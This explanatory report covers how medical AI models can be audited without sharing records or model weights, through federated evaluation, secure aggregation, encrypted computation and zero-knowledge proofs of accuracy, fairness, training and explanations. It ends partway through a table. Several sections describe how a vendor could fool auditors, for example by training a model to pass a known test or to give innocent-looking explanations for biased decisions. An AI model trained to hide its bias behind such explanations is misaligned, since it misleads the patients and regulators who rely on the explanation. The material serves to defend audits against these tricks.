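An auditor needs results from many hospitals to find out whether a model performs well and fairly across patients, but most hospitals cannot simply send out their records. In *federated evaluation*, each hospital runs the model on its own patients' records and sends back only the scores. In 2022, researchers tested 41 models at 32 institutions this way and found weaknesses that a test at a single hospital could have missed. But each hospital normally receives a copy of the model, and the auditor has to trust each hospital's data. Cryptography can hide the model during the test, but it takes a lot of computing time and cannot show that a hospital's data are true.

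### How MedPerf runs a test

MedPerf, the MLCommons platform that recently added enclaves, began as a tool for federated evaluation. Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023), in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, describe the procedure:

1. A committee designs the test. Its members can include regulators, clinicians, patient representatives, hospitals and vendors. They define the clinical task, which patients to include, how experts should label the cases and how to score the models.
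2. The committee registers three software packages with MedPerf. One prepares a hospital's data, one contains an example model, and one calculates the scores.
3. A vendor packages its own model in the same format, uploads it to an online store and asks the committee to include it.
4. Each hospital selects and labels its cases and runs the preparation software. It registers a description of the dataset but keeps the records on its own machines.
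5. The hospital downloads the model and the scoring software and runs them on its records.
6. The hospital looks at the scores and decides whether to send them to MedPerf's server.

The server holds neither models nor records. *MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2021) sets out the original design, in which owners register fingerprints of both. An auditor could later use the model's fingerprint to check whether the model a vendor sells is the one the hospitals tested. The design also denies new code any network access, so a malicious model cannot send patient records out of the hospital.

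In the last step, someone at the hospital checks what it sends out, which protects patients but also lets the hospital hold back a result it dislikes. An auditor should therefore ask how many hospitals ran the model as well as how many reported a score.

### What the first tests found

The first pilots covered outlining brain tumors, outlining the pancreas, and recognizing the stages of an operation on video. The brain and pancreas pilots used public datasets, with each dataset standing in for a hospital, while the surgical videos were private. Other experiments ran the platform in the cloud. The pilots and cloud experiments mainly tested whether the software worked. The teams liked it but complained of thin documentation, too little information about the datasets, and poor error messages.

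A much larger test came from the Federated Tumor Segmentation challenge (FeTS), a competition for models that outline brain tumors on MRI scans. Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025), in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, report results for 2,625 test cases from six continents. They scored each outline by its overlap with an expert's outline. The score is twice the shared volume divided by the sum of the two outlines' volumes, so 1 is a perfect match. If each outline contains 100 small cubes of tissue and they share 90, the score is 0.9.

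The top-ranked model had a median score above 0.9 at most institutions, compared with about 0.83 for agreement between experts outlining the same tumor. But scores dropped at several institutions, and the model failed on individual patients even at hospitals that had supplied some of its training data. The best models differed little at any one hospital, while scores varied much more between hospitals, so a hospital choosing among the leading models may find a test on its own patients more useful than a ranking. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* that one model in later FeTS work was 95% accurate at one institution and 63% at another.

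The scores alone rarely explain such a gap. Zenk and colleagues had little information about the patients and scanners at each site, and they could examine failed cases only in the part of the test data they held centrally. In those cases, they found, for example, that models had mistaken signs of another disease for swelling around the tumor.

Running the models was easier than setting up the software. All 41 models together took 86 hours for 100 patients on one graphics chip. Setup took several weeks of emails and video calls, and five institutions ran only some of the models because of technical faults.

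Some of the experts' outlines were also wrong. After the competition, 16 institutions were able to share the outlines for 1,201 patients, and an organizer who reviewed them found major errors in 125 (10.4%). Some outlines were empty, some scans were duplicates, and in 43 cases the outline included blood mistaken for tumor. Leaving these cases out did not change the results significantly. But the organizers found the errors only because hospitals shared the data, and they could not check the outlines for the other half of the test cases.

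A hospital can look for such errors without sharing anything. Zenk and colleagues ran a good model on the cases and sorted them by how well its outline matched the expert's. The worst-matching fifth contained 54.4% of the cases with major errors, so a second expert could check those first.

At many FeTS hospitals, the experts had corrected outlines from earlier AI models rather than drawing their own. This saves time but may favor new models that resemble the old ones.

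### The model still has to travel

MedPerf as described in 2023 protects the records much better than the model. A hospital that downloads a model could copy its parameters, and Karargyris and colleagues left vendors to protect their own models until a later version. MedPerf's standard terms were meant to prohibit reverse engineering, but a vendor would struggle to prove that a hospital had broken them. This matters little to an academic group that publishes its model anyway, but a company that sells its model has more reason to refuse to take part.

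A vendor can instead keep the model on its own server and let the hospital's software send cases to it. Karargyris and colleagues planned for this too, since some large language models are available only this way. But then the records go to the vendor, and the hospital must rely on the vendor's promise to follow privacy law.

MLCommons has since worked on this weakness. It built a proof of concept with Intel and the University of Notre Dame in which a hospital places its dataset in an enclave and sets rules on how others may use it. The Google Cloud version, launched in August 2026, runs the enclaves on Google's machines instead of the hospital's, so the records leave the hospital in encrypted form. The FeTS researchers already use this version.

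The platform has also become easier to run. MLCommons added a browser interface and used it to test a brain tumor model on 1,568 scans at seven sites in North America and Europe. The study's lead investigator said that, unlike in 2022, the sites had no significant delays for technical support.

Similar tests exist outside medicine. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a "double-blind" evaluation of one of its Gemini models, with partners including MLCommons. The evaluation was designed to prevent Google from using the confidential test questions to improve later models.

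### Adding up scores that stay secret

A hospital may want to keep even its totals private, for example because an insurer could use them in a billing dispute. *Secure aggregation* lets an auditor learn the sum of several hospitals' totals without learning any single hospital's total.

Suppose three hospitals test a model that detects sepsis. It finds 18 of 25 true cases at hospital A, 40 of 50 at hospital B and 7 of 20 at hospital C. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number between 0 and 999, called a mask. One hospital in the pair adds the mask to the number of cases the model found there, and the other subtracts it. Each hospital then adds or subtracts multiples of 1,000 until its result is between 0 and 999, so 1,065 becomes 65 and −974 becomes 26.

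| Hospital | Cases detected | Mask shared with A | Mask shared with B | Mask shared with C | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | | +412 | +250 | 680 |
| B | 40 | −412 | | +731 | 359 |
| C | 7 | −250 | −731 | | 26 |
| Sum | 65 | | | | 1,065, or 65 |

Each number the auditor receives looks random, but every mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel in the sum. The hospitals mask their counts of true cases the same way, and these add up to 95. The auditor learns that the model detected 65 of the 95 cases, a *sensitivity* of 68.4%.

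The hospitals need new masks for the second sum. If hospital A reused its old one, it would send 687 for its 25 true cases. The auditor could subtract the 680 that A sent for the first sum and learn that the model had missed seven cases there.

The method also has to work when a hospital drops out. If hospital C's connection failed, the numbers from A and B would add up to 1,039, or 39, instead of their true total of 58. In a practical solution that Google researchers published in 2017, each participant gives the others pieces of its secrets in advance. If enough participants remain, they can combine these pieces to remove the leftover masks.

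The larger problem is that the total hides the model's poor performance at one hospital. Its sensitivity was 72% at hospital A, 80% at hospital B and 35% at hospital C. Hospital C had only 20 cases, but chance alone would rarely produce a result this low if the model worked equally well everywhere. An auditor who saw only the overall figure of 68.4% would miss the kind of local failure that FeTS revealed.

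The hospitals could reveal the failure without saying where it happened. Each would submit a 1 if the model detected fewer than half of its cases and a 0 if not, masked as before. The total would be 1, so the auditor would know that one hospital had a problem and could ask for a closer look. The committee must agree on such questions before the test, and must also consider whether the totals could reveal anything about individual patients.

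### Testing a hidden model on hidden records

Secure aggregation protects the scores, but each hospital still needs the model to produce them. *Secure multiparty computation* removes that need by letting the hospital and the vendor run the model together without either seeing the other's input.

The main difficulty is multiplying a number from the record by a weight from the model. Suppose the hospital's number is 4 and the vendor's weight is 3, with arithmetic modulo 97 as in the earlier proof. Before the test, a setup step gives the hospital two random numbers, 60 and 50, and gives the vendor 20 and 83. It chooses them so that 60 × 20 and 50 + 83 leave the same remainder, 36, when divided by 97.

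1. The hospital subtracts 60 from its 4 and sends the result, −56, or 41.
2. The vendor subtracts 20 from its 3 and sends the result, −17, or 80.
3. The hospital multiplies the vendor's 80 by its own 4 and adds 50. This gives 370, or 79.
4. The vendor multiplies the hospital's 41 by its own 20 and adds 83. This gives 903, or 30.
5. The two results, 79 and 30, add up to 109, or 12, which is 4 × 3.

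Neither side learns anything from the numbers they exchanged, 41 and 80, because the random numbers used to make them could have been anything. In a real test, the two sides would not reveal the 12 either, since the hospital could divide it by 4 and learn the weight. Each side would keep its half of the answer and use it in the next step. They would combine the halves only when the model has produced its prediction.

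A neural network needs very many multiplications, and comparing two hidden numbers takes even more messages than multiplying them. *Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing* (Soin, Bhatu and colleagues, 2021) measured this overhead for a chest X-ray model with 7 million parameters. The test used 1,149 images from seven sites in the United States and India, and two ordinary cloud machines stood in for the hospital and the vendor.

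| | Ordinary test | Secure test |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one X-ray | about 0.3 seconds | 15 minutes |
| Data exchanged for one X-ray | not needed | 60 gigabytes |
| Average AUROC, Stanford images | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Average AUROC, images from the other six sites | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The secure test was about 3,000 times slower but just as accurate. At these rates, testing all 1,149 images one after another would take 12 days and generate about 69 terabytes of traffic. Using many machines at once could shorten the time but not reduce the traffic. Soin and colleagues argue that the whole project could still finish sooner, because legal agreements to share records or models take weeks or months. That is plausible for a one-time test of a few hundred images. But they did not compare the costs, and hospitals might still want a contract before exchanging terabytes of data with a vendor.

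An earlier system from some of the same researchers used a third computer to speed up the work. Alvarez-Valle, Bhatu and colleagues (2020), in *Secure Medical Image Analysis with CrypTFlow*, used it to outline organs and tumors on three-dimensional CT scans, which takes much more computation than classifying an X-ray. But the hospital and the vendor each have to trust that the third computer's owner will not secretly cooperate with the other.

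*Homomorphic encryption* requires fewer messages between the hospital and the vendor. The hospital encrypts the record and sends it to the vendor, who runs the model on the encrypted numbers. For example, the vendor can multiply an encrypted 4 by 3 to get an encrypted 12, without learning that the original number was 4. The vendor returns an encrypted prediction that only the hospital can decrypt, and the model never leaves the vendor's server.

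Homomorphic encryption handles the curved functions in neural networks poorly, because the vendor has to replace them with long chains of additions and multiplications. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (Galanopoulos, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) tried this with a DNA model of 100 million parameters. A fully encrypted version ran one of the model's 12 blocks, but chaining the blocks together took more than the graphics chip's 80 gigabytes of memory.

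Galanopoulos and colleagues therefore let the owner of the DNA help. The vendor's computer did the multiplications on encrypted data. At every curved function, it sent the results to the owner, who decrypted them, applied the function and returned the answer under fresh encryption. This version took 6,683 seconds, or almost two hours, to label one stretch of 600 DNA letters correctly. It protects the DNA but not the model, because the owner sees so many intermediate values that a determined owner could work out the parameters with little effort. The researchers acknowledge this and claim no secrecy for the model.

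A model runs faster when less of its data is encrypted. In *Encrypt What Matters* (2026), an image model took 4,517.7 seconds when everything was encrypted and 251.1 seconds when only a chosen region of the image was. A hospital could use partial encryption only if the rest of the scan revealed nothing about the patient, which may be hard to confirm.

Small models are a better fit for now. *Lightweight Multi-Class Support Vector Machine-Based Medical Diagnosis System with Privacy Preservation* (Abdelfattah, Baza and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier that uses 34 facts about a patient to distinguish six skin diseases. A cloud server receives the facts and the model encrypted and can read neither.

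### What if someone enters false data?

The medical systems just described assume that everyone follows the procedure. Abdelfattah and colleagues call their attackers "honest-but-curious", meaning they follow the steps but try to read other people's secrets. Some stronger protocols catch participants who deviate from the steps, but even these only ensure that the answer is computed correctly from whatever numbers people enter.

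Suppose hospital C wants the sepsis model to look good and reports 17 detected cases instead of 7. The masks still cancel, and the auditor gets 75 of 95, or 78.9%. A vendor could also cheat by entering a better model than the one it sells. Secrecy makes both kinds of cheating harder to catch because nobody can look at the inputs afterward.

The simplest defense is to rule out impossible numbers. In *ACORN*, a system that Bell, Gascón and colleagues presented in 2023, each participant adds a zero-knowledge proof that its hidden number lies within an agreed range. That would stop hospital C from reporting 170 cases out of 20, but not from falsely reporting 17, which is within the range.

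*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) goes further with a system called Arc. Participants commit to their data and models in advance, and the joint computation checks that the hidden inputs match those commitments. Recomputing an ordinary fingerprint inside a secure computation would be very slow, so Arc uses a shortcut similar to the one in sumcheck.

Suppose a hospital has committed to the four numbers 4, 3, 1 and 2, which define the formula 4 + 3*r* + *r*² + 2*r*³. The participants pick a random *r*, such as 5, and the hospital opens its commitment at that value, which gives 294, or 3 modulo 97. The participants also compute the formula from the numbers the hospital actually entered. If the hospital had changed the second number from 3 to 5, they would get 304, or 13 modulo 97, and stop the test. As with sumcheck, a switch would almost never pass in a large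 field, and masking keeps the opened value from revealing anything about the list. *Artemis*, a later system by Lycklama and colleagues, does this kind of matching with less computation in zero-knowledge proofs about large models.

With such a check, a regulator that holds the commitment to the approved model could confirm that hospitals tested only that model. A hospital could also commit to its cases before learning which model it would test, so that it could not pick cases to favor a vendor.

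The check would still pass if hospital C had recorded false diagnoses before it committed to them. A laboratory can sign a blood result, but no machine can sign the judgment that a patient had sepsis or that an outline follows the edge of a tumor. In FeTS, a person had to look at the images to find the bad outlines.

### Environments, registries and laboratories

Institutions can also protect records and models with locked rooms, staff and contracts. These arrangements need no new mathematics, and people can look at the data when something seems wrong.

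A *trusted research environment* is a secure computer system where auditors and other approved researchers can analyze copies of health records, usually with names removed. Staff check everything the researchers want to take out. The records do move once, from the hospital to the environment, but they do not go to each new auditor.

Kavianpour, Sutherland and colleagues (2022), in *Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments*, interviewed people who run such environments, mostly in Britain. None of the 22 participants reported a breach serious enough to notify the authorities. All let researchers export totals, and many set a minimum of five or ten people for each cell of a table. Only five let researchers export an AI model they had trained inside, and eight prohibited it because someone could hide patient data among the parameters. No participant believed software could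 yet replace the people who check exports.

An audit would avoid the hardest of these problems, because the model comes from outside and only the totals have to leave the environment. The vendor would have to trust the environment's staff with its model, much as it trusts a court's expert under a protective order. If hundreds of models needed a new test after every update, the staff might not have time to run them all.

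Public and charitable money pays for much of this in Britain. In 2025 the government and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, announced up to £600 million for a national service to give researchers secure access to health data. The European Health Data Space will require similar secure environments across the EU.

A *registry* follows models in routine use. The American College of Radiology runs one called Assess-AI. Radiology practices submit the AI's findings, along with details about the patient and the scanner, and the registry compares those findings with the radiologists' reports. This could reveal that a model started to disagree with radiologists after a hospital bought a new scanner. But if the radiologists saw the AI's answer first, agreement may mean only that they followed it. Practices pay fees to join the College's registries, so the data include only patients from practices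 that chose to join and could afford the fees.

An *assurance laboratory* tests models for anyone who asks, as a crash-test laboratory does for cars. In late 2023, Shah, Halamka and colleagues, including two federal officials, proposed a national network of them in the medical journal *JAMA*. Progress has been modest. BeeKeeperAI's service, the first that CHAI certified, had no models to test when it opened. Because vendors order the tests, a laboratory that finds too many faults may lose customers.

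MedPerf's software is free, and MLCommons members, including technology companies, support its development. The hospitals still have to collect and label their cases, which takes expert time. Karargyris and colleagues noted in 2021 that a hospital may carry more of the risk of sharing data while the model's developer gets more of the benefit. Insurers and patients would also gain from independent tests, but none of these arrangements makes insurers pay for them except Yang's proposed Medicaid audit teams, which the state would fund and whose results would be public.

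## Can a vendor prove accuracy, fairness or reasons without opening the model?

A vendor can prove that its secret model reached a certain accuracy on a set of test cases, treated two groups of patients alike by some measure, or explained a result by an agreed method. Proofs about the training data also exist, though one of the two tested on medical data proves less than claimed. All these proofs cover more than a single diagnosis, so they can help an auditor judge whether a model performs well and fairly across patients. But each proof covers only the test cases, measure and data named in it, so a vendor that chooses these itself can prove something true but misleading.

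### Proving a test score

The simplest method repeats the proof of a single result for every case in a test. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, built an early system that does this for many kinds of model:

1. The vendor publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights.
2. It runs the model on a public set of test cases with known answers.
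3. For each case, it proves that the model with this fingerprint gives this output.
4. Anyone can check the proofs and count the correct outputs.
5. A hospital that later doubts a result can ask for a proof that the model with the same fingerprint produces it.

The proofs hide the model's weights but reveal its general architecture. They also reveal every output, which a competitor could use to train a copy of the model. The vendor can keep the outputs private by proving only the final score, but this takes more computation. A single score can also hide problems. South and colleagues give the example of a face recognition model whose overall accuracy conceals much better results for white and male faces.

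The table shows how long their system took to prove one output, and how long 10,000 such proofs would take one after another.

| Model | Parameters | One proof | 10,000 proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 30 | 0.1 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Random forest (a set of decision trees) | 80 | 2.9 seconds | 8 hours |
| Small image network | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 9 hours |
| Small language model | 250,000 | 46 minutes | 322 days |

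Newer systems are much faster. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), an auditor picks pieces of text and the developer proves how well its language model performs on them. Generating each proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with just over a billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and checking it took less than half a second.

### Who picks the test cases, and when?

South and colleagues acknowledge that a vendor could train its model to pass a known test, as Luck and colleagues did in the experiment described at the start. Luck and colleagues also reviewed nine published systems for proving accuracy, fairness or privacy, and found six at least partly vulnerable to this kind of cheating, usually because the vendor could know or choose the data before committing to its model.

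The remedy is for the vendor to commit to the model before the auditor draws fresh test cases at random. The vendor then proves its score on those cases. *zkLLMPoT* follows this order, as does one of the nine older systems, by Daniel Kang and colleagues. That older system also makes the vendor deposit money, which the vendor loses if it cannot prove the accuracy it promised.

The auditor also needs enough cases. Suppose a regulator wants a model to be wrong about at most 10% of patients. Chance could push the measured error slightly above the true one, so the auditor allows a margin δ and passes any model with a measured error of up to 10% + δ. Luck and colleagues show that a model whose true error is above 10% + 2δ will pass a test of *n* cases with a probability of at most

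2*e*^(−2*n*δ²)

With 10,000 cases and a margin of 2 percentage points, this is about 0.0007, so a pass gives the auditor good reason to believe the true error is no more than 14%. At the same confidence, halving the margin to 1 point takes 40,000 cases. With only 1,000 cases, the margin rises to about 6 points, and a pass shows only that the error is below about 22%.

These are large numbers for medicine, where experts may have to label each case. The University of Michigan's hospital had only 2,552 stays with sepsis in ten months. The auditor also cannot reuse cases, because the vendor learns them during the test.

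The procedure hides the model from the auditor, but the vendor still sees the test cases. A hospital that supplied real records would therefore need a legal basis for sharing them, or would need to combine the proof with the slower methods for testing a hidden model on hidden records. The result also applies only to patients like those in the test.

### Proving that a model treats two groups alike

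Franzese, Shahin Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, designed a way for a company to prove that its model is fair to two groups. The simplest of the four measures they consider is *demographic parity*, which compares how often the model gives each group a favorable result. For a sepsis alarm, where an alarm can bring earlier treatment, the gap between groups A and B would be

gap = | P(alarm | A) − P(alarm | B) |

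Here P(alarm | A) is the share of patients in group A for whom the alarm sounds. The vendor has to prove that the gap is no larger than a public limit, such as 0.05.

Franzese and colleagues did not design OATH for hospitals in particular, but a hospital could use it like this:

1. The vendor commits to its model and proves to a regulator that the gap is small on a set of calibration data.
2. The hospital sends patients' data to the vendor and gets results as usual. It also gives the regulator a commitment to each patient's data and result, so that the vendor cannot change them later.
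3. The vendor proves that the gap was small across these real patients too, and that a random sample of the results came from the committed model.

The regulator sees neither the parameters nor the patients' data. The hospital's part takes about 0.23 seconds per patient. The rest happens later and averages 0.005 seconds per patient for a logistic regression, or 9.7 seconds for a network with 42.5 million parameters. *FairZK* (2025) reports proofs 96 to 161 times faster than OATH's approach for some small models when both run on the same proof software.

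Checking real patients is OATH's main advantage. The vendor may supply the calibration data, which makes the first proof easy to rig, but the vendor has less control over which patients a hospital treats. OATH assumes that the vendor and its customers are not working together. This assumption is reasonable for a sepsis alarm but doubtful for a billing tool like the anemia model, because the hospital and the vendor both gain if the tool suggests too many diagnoses.

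### Equal alarms, unequal care

A valid proof of demographic parity can leave serious harm undetected. Suppose the sepsis alarm monitors 200 patients in each group, and 40 in each group develop sepsis.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 200 | 200 |
| Patients with sepsis | 40 | 40 |
| Alarms for patients with sepsis | 36 | 20 |
| Alarms for patients without sepsis | 4 | 20 |
| All alarms | 40 | 40 |
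| Share of patients with an alarm | 20% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases caught | 90% | 50% |

The alarm sounds for 40 of 200 patients in each group, so the gap is |0.20 − 0.20| = 0, and the vendor can prove perfect demographic parity. But the alarm misses 4 patients with sepsis in group A and 20 in group B. *Equality of opportunity*, another measure OATH supports, compares only the patients who have sepsis and would show a gap of |0.90 − 0.50| = 0.40.

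An accurate model can also fail a demographic parity test. If 20 of 200 patients in group A and 60 of 200 in group B had sepsis, an alarm that caught every case and gave no false alarms would go off for 10% of group A and 30% of group B. It would fail the test because of the 0.20 gap between those rates.

Equality of opportunity is therefore a better measure for a sepsis alarm, but it is harder to check. The regulator needs to know which patients had sepsis, which the hospital finds out only later, and the answer depends on the definition of sepsis. For both measures, the hospital must also have recorded each patient's group correctly, because the proof does not check this.

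A patient may care less about averages than about whether the model would have treated a similar person from another group the same way. FairProof, an earlier system, provides a certificate about this for each result. It needs no test set, so the vendor cannot rig one, but it gives no assurance before the model is in use. Franzese and colleagues report a wait of about four minutes per result for a network with only 130 parameters.

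### Opening the training data to questions

A vendor can also commit to the data it used to train the model. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-stage system called ZkAudit. First, the vendor commits to its training data and weights, and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can then ask for calculations on both, and the vendor proves that each answer is correct. For example, a regulator could ask how many of the training patients were women over 80, or what the model's demographic parity gap was across all the training patients.

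ZkAudit hides the data and the weights but not the model's architecture. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested it on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems. Their audits included checks for copyright and censorship, and they report little or no loss of accuracy. They did not test a clinical model.

Checking whether a model is fair to its training patients would not show how it treats new ones. Confidential-PROFITT has the same weakness. It proves that a decision tree came from a training method designed to be fair, but Luck and colleagues point out that its guarantee concerns a dataset the vendor chose.

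The first stage also takes a lot of computation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that proving training is much harder than proving a single result, because training runs for a long time, each step depends on the one before, and many steps involve random choices. Two newer systems are designed to reduce this computation, and both have been tried on medical data.

### Was the model tuned on the approved dataset?

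In *ZKPROV*, Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025) aim to show a user that an answer came from a model trained on an approved dataset, without revealing the data or the weights. They avoid proving the training itself. They tuned Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on 800 of about 1,000 biomedical questions from PubMedQA, a public collection.

1. An authority, such as a hospital, signs a description of the dataset that includes its fingerprint.
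2. The vendor tunes the model and commits to how much each weight changed.
3. The vendor uses the signed description to generate a list of random-looking numbers. It multiplies each weight change by one of these numbers and adds up the products.
4. It proves that the signature is valid, that the sum is correct, and that the changes are the difference between the original model and the tuned one. It also ties the proof to the user's question and the answer.

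The checks that Namazi and colleagues describe do not prove their claim that the model could not have reached its final state without the approved data. Suppose tuning on the approved data changed two weights by 2 and −1, and the numbers from the signed description are 3 and 5. The sum is 2 × 3 − 1 × 5 = 1. If unapproved data had changed the weights by 4 and 0 instead, the sum would be 12. The vendor could prove that sum just as easily, and the user doesn't know what the sum should be. The proof therefore shows that the vendor had a signed description of an approved dataset, but not that it trained the model on that dataset.

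The checks also do not show that the tuned model wrote the answer. Namazi and colleagues suggest combining ZKPROV with a separate proof that it did. They assume the authority is honest.

The proving time is uncertain too. The paper gives 0.8 to 1.5 seconds on a laptop in one place and 122 seconds in another. The three times it lists for models with 8, 16 and 32 layers are also identical to those for one, two and three datasets, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

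### Proving the training of a tree model

*ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to prove that an XGBoost model, a type often used with tables of patient data, was trained correctly. XGBoost builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. A tree might first test whether a patient's hemoglobin is below 10 and then whether she lost more than a liter of blood.

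ZKBoost starts from the finished trees and checks that the standard training method would have produced them, because repeating the whole training inside a proof would be very slow. For each tree, the vendor proves which end point every training patient reaches and that no other question would have divided the patients better at any branch. The data and the trees, including their shapes, stay hidden.

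In a test on 569 breast cancer cases with 30 measurements each, proving the training of 100 trees took 19 minutes over a fast local connection and 32 minutes over a slower one. The two computers exchanged 52 gigabytes of data. The proving time grows in proportion to the number of trees but depends much less on the number of patients, so proofs may be feasible for larger clinical datasets.

ZKBoost trains a version of XGBoost that uses rounded numbers, and the hospital would have to use that version too. Its accuracy stayed within 1 percentage point of ordinary XGBoost's. ZKBoost handles only yes-or-no predictions, and the auditor's computer has to take part while the vendor makes the proof. The proof would convince a regulator that took part, but the regulator could not pass it on to an insurer or a court.

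### Why the right data can still be bad data

ZKBoost proves that a model was trained on a particular dataset, not that the dataset was accurate. Suppose the vendor trained the anemia model on past bills from hospitals that reported the condition too often. The model would learn to overreport it too, and the proof of its training would still pass. A proof of training would not have exposed the bias in Optum's score for extra care either.

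The vendor can prove more about the dataset, for example that every record came from an approved source. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their record with their own key. The vendor would then prove that every record had a valid signature from a different person, so it could not invent patients or count one patient more than once. They have not built this, and consider it hard to do efficiently.

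In a hospital, the laboratory or the treating doctor could sign instead. But a doctor who made a wrong diagnosis would sign it too, so auditors still need people to examine a sample of the training records, perhaps inside a secure research environment. A commitment would show that these were the records the vendor used.

### Proving an explanation

When an insurer uses a model to refuse a treatment, the patient may want a reason more than an accuracy score. The insurer has an incentive to give a reason that is hard to contest. It could explain the decision using a different model, or adjust the settings until the explanation looks harmless. A summary of *ExpProof* from the 2025 ICML conference presents the system as a response to this problem and cites the GDPR's right to an explanation.

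Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, use a popular method called LIME, which approximates a complicated model with a simple one near a particular case. For our patient with suspected anemia, it would work like this:

1. Create 300 slightly altered copies of her data. One has a hemoglobin value that is a little higher, for example, and another has a little less blood loss.
2. Run the model on every copy.
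3. Find a simple formula, with one weight for each fact about the patient, that comes close to reproducing the model's answers. Copies that resemble her most count the most.
4. Report the facts with the largest weights.

The explanation might be that low hemoglobin counted strongly toward the diagnosis, blood loss counted somewhat, and age hardly mattered.

With ExpProof, the vendor commits to a model in advance and proves that it used this model for both the result and the explanation. The vendor and the customer each contribute a random number, and the two numbers determine the altered copies, so the vendor cannot pick copies that suit it. Finding the best formula inside the proof would be slow, so the vendor finds it outside the proof and proves only that no other formula could do much better. The weights stay secret, but the architecture is public.

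Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on income and credit data. The models were tiny. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, and the forests had five or six trees. For the neural networks, a proof took up to 1.5 minutes to make and about 0.12 seconds to check. Rounding the networks' weights lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point.

If Dun & Bradstreet had used such a system, CK, the Austrian woman who was refused a phone contract, could have checked whether the explanation she received came from the formula that scored her.

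### An honest explanation can still be wrong

ExpProof shows that the vendor followed LIME's method, but LIME can miss the feature a model's answer depends on. Suppose the anemia model suggests the diagnosis whenever hemoglobin is below 10, and our patient's is 6. Hemoglobin will also be far below 10 in all the slightly altered copies of her record, so the model gives the same answer for each. LIME therefore assigns no importance to any feature, even though hemoglobin decided the result.

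For such cases, Yadav and colleagues offer a variant called BorderLIME, which moves away from the patient's data in several directions until the model's answer changes, then explains the model's behavior at the nearest such point. In our example, that point would be close to a hemoglobin of 10, and the explanation would correctly name hemoglobin. This explanation is more useful, although strictly speaking it describes a borderline patient rather than the one who asked. Proofs took 4.85 minutes for BorderLIME, compared with 1.17 minutes for the ordinary method.

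A more serious objection is that a vendor could train a model to make biased decisions and still produce innocent-looking explanations. ExpProof would then prove that the vendor had computed a misleading explanation correctly. Yadav and colleagues accept this, and say that a trustworthy explanation must be faithful to the model, hard to manipulate, and checkable while the model stays secret. They say their system provides only the last. They recommend adding a proof of training to stop a vendor from corrupting the model itself.

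A proof of training would help only if the auditor knew and approved of the training method. It could show that the vendor had not added a hidden goal of making explanations look innocent, but it would not remove a bias that came from the data. A patient who contests a refusal should therefore treat a proven explanation as a starting point and ask for the result to be recalculated with the disputed fact changed. The vendor could also prove that second result, which would not depend on LIME's approximation.

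### Would a regulator accept such a proof?

Researchers often present these proofs as a way to help regulators. Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri (2025), in *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, argue that the proofs could provide the auditable evidence that laws such as the EU's AI Act call for. Their survey also found that most research addresses proofs of single results, and much less addresses data preparation or model training.

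These are arguments that regulators could use such proofs, but they don't show that any regulator does. The tests of ZKPROV, ZKBoost and ExpProof used public datasets, and none of the three papers reports that a regulator accepted a proof as evidence. A vendor that wants to rely on a proof would have to ask its regulator beforehand what the proof must show.

A vendor could attach a proof to the test results it files with the FDA. But if the vendor had chosen the test cases itself, the proof would only show that it hadn't misreported the score. To learn how the model performs on other patients, the FDA would have to keep its own test cases secret until the vendor had committed to the model. The FDA would also have to choose the fairness measure and the settings for explanations. For each new model or major update, it would need thousands of fresh patient records with reliable diagnoses, and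 those records may be harder to obtain than the proof.

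## Can the medical judgment itself be checked without showing the record?

The medical judgment generally cannot be checked unless someone qualified reads the record and vouches for what it shows. The proofs described so far work because the model's calculation is a fixed formula. Nobody has a formula for whether advice was medically sound for one patient, and in October 2026 Chiesa and colleagues proved that the lack of one can make a zero-knowledge proof impossible. They also proved that this obstacle disappears if the physician judging the advice signs each answer. But that physician then sees the record, and another physician might have answered differently.

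### Fit to work at heights

In the earlier example of the worker who must be fit to work at heights, suppose an AI system has read his medical records and concluded that he is fit. His employer wants to check this conclusion without seeing the records. Chiesa and colleagues describe the check as a computer program that can send questions to a physician, such as whether a fainting spell two years ago still matters. The program receives only the physician's answers, not the knowledge or reasoning behind them. In the theory of proofs, an outside source of answers like this is called an *oracle*. A laboratory test is also an oracle, because the only way to learn its result is to run it.

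The employer needs to be convinced that

*D*^*f*(*x*, *w*) = 1

Here *w* is the worker's records, *x* is the conclusion plus information that identifies the worker, *f* is the physician, and *D* is the program, which outputs 1 if the physician's answers support the conclusion. The AI system is the prover and the employer is the verifier. Both may question the physician.

Some of the program's steps are the physician's answers. If the employer doubts an answer, he has to ask the same question himself, and the question contains the medical details he is not supposed to see.

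### The secret row

Chiesa and colleagues formalize this difficulty as a theorem by replacing the physician with a *random oracle*, which answers each new question with random bits and gives the same answer whenever the question is repeated. Its answers form a table with a row for every possible record and a column for every question, where 0 means no objection and 1 means an objection. The prover claims that some row is all zeros, meaning that its record draws no objections, and keeps secret which record it is.

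In this small example, records are three bits long, so there are eight of them.

| Possible record | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 001 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
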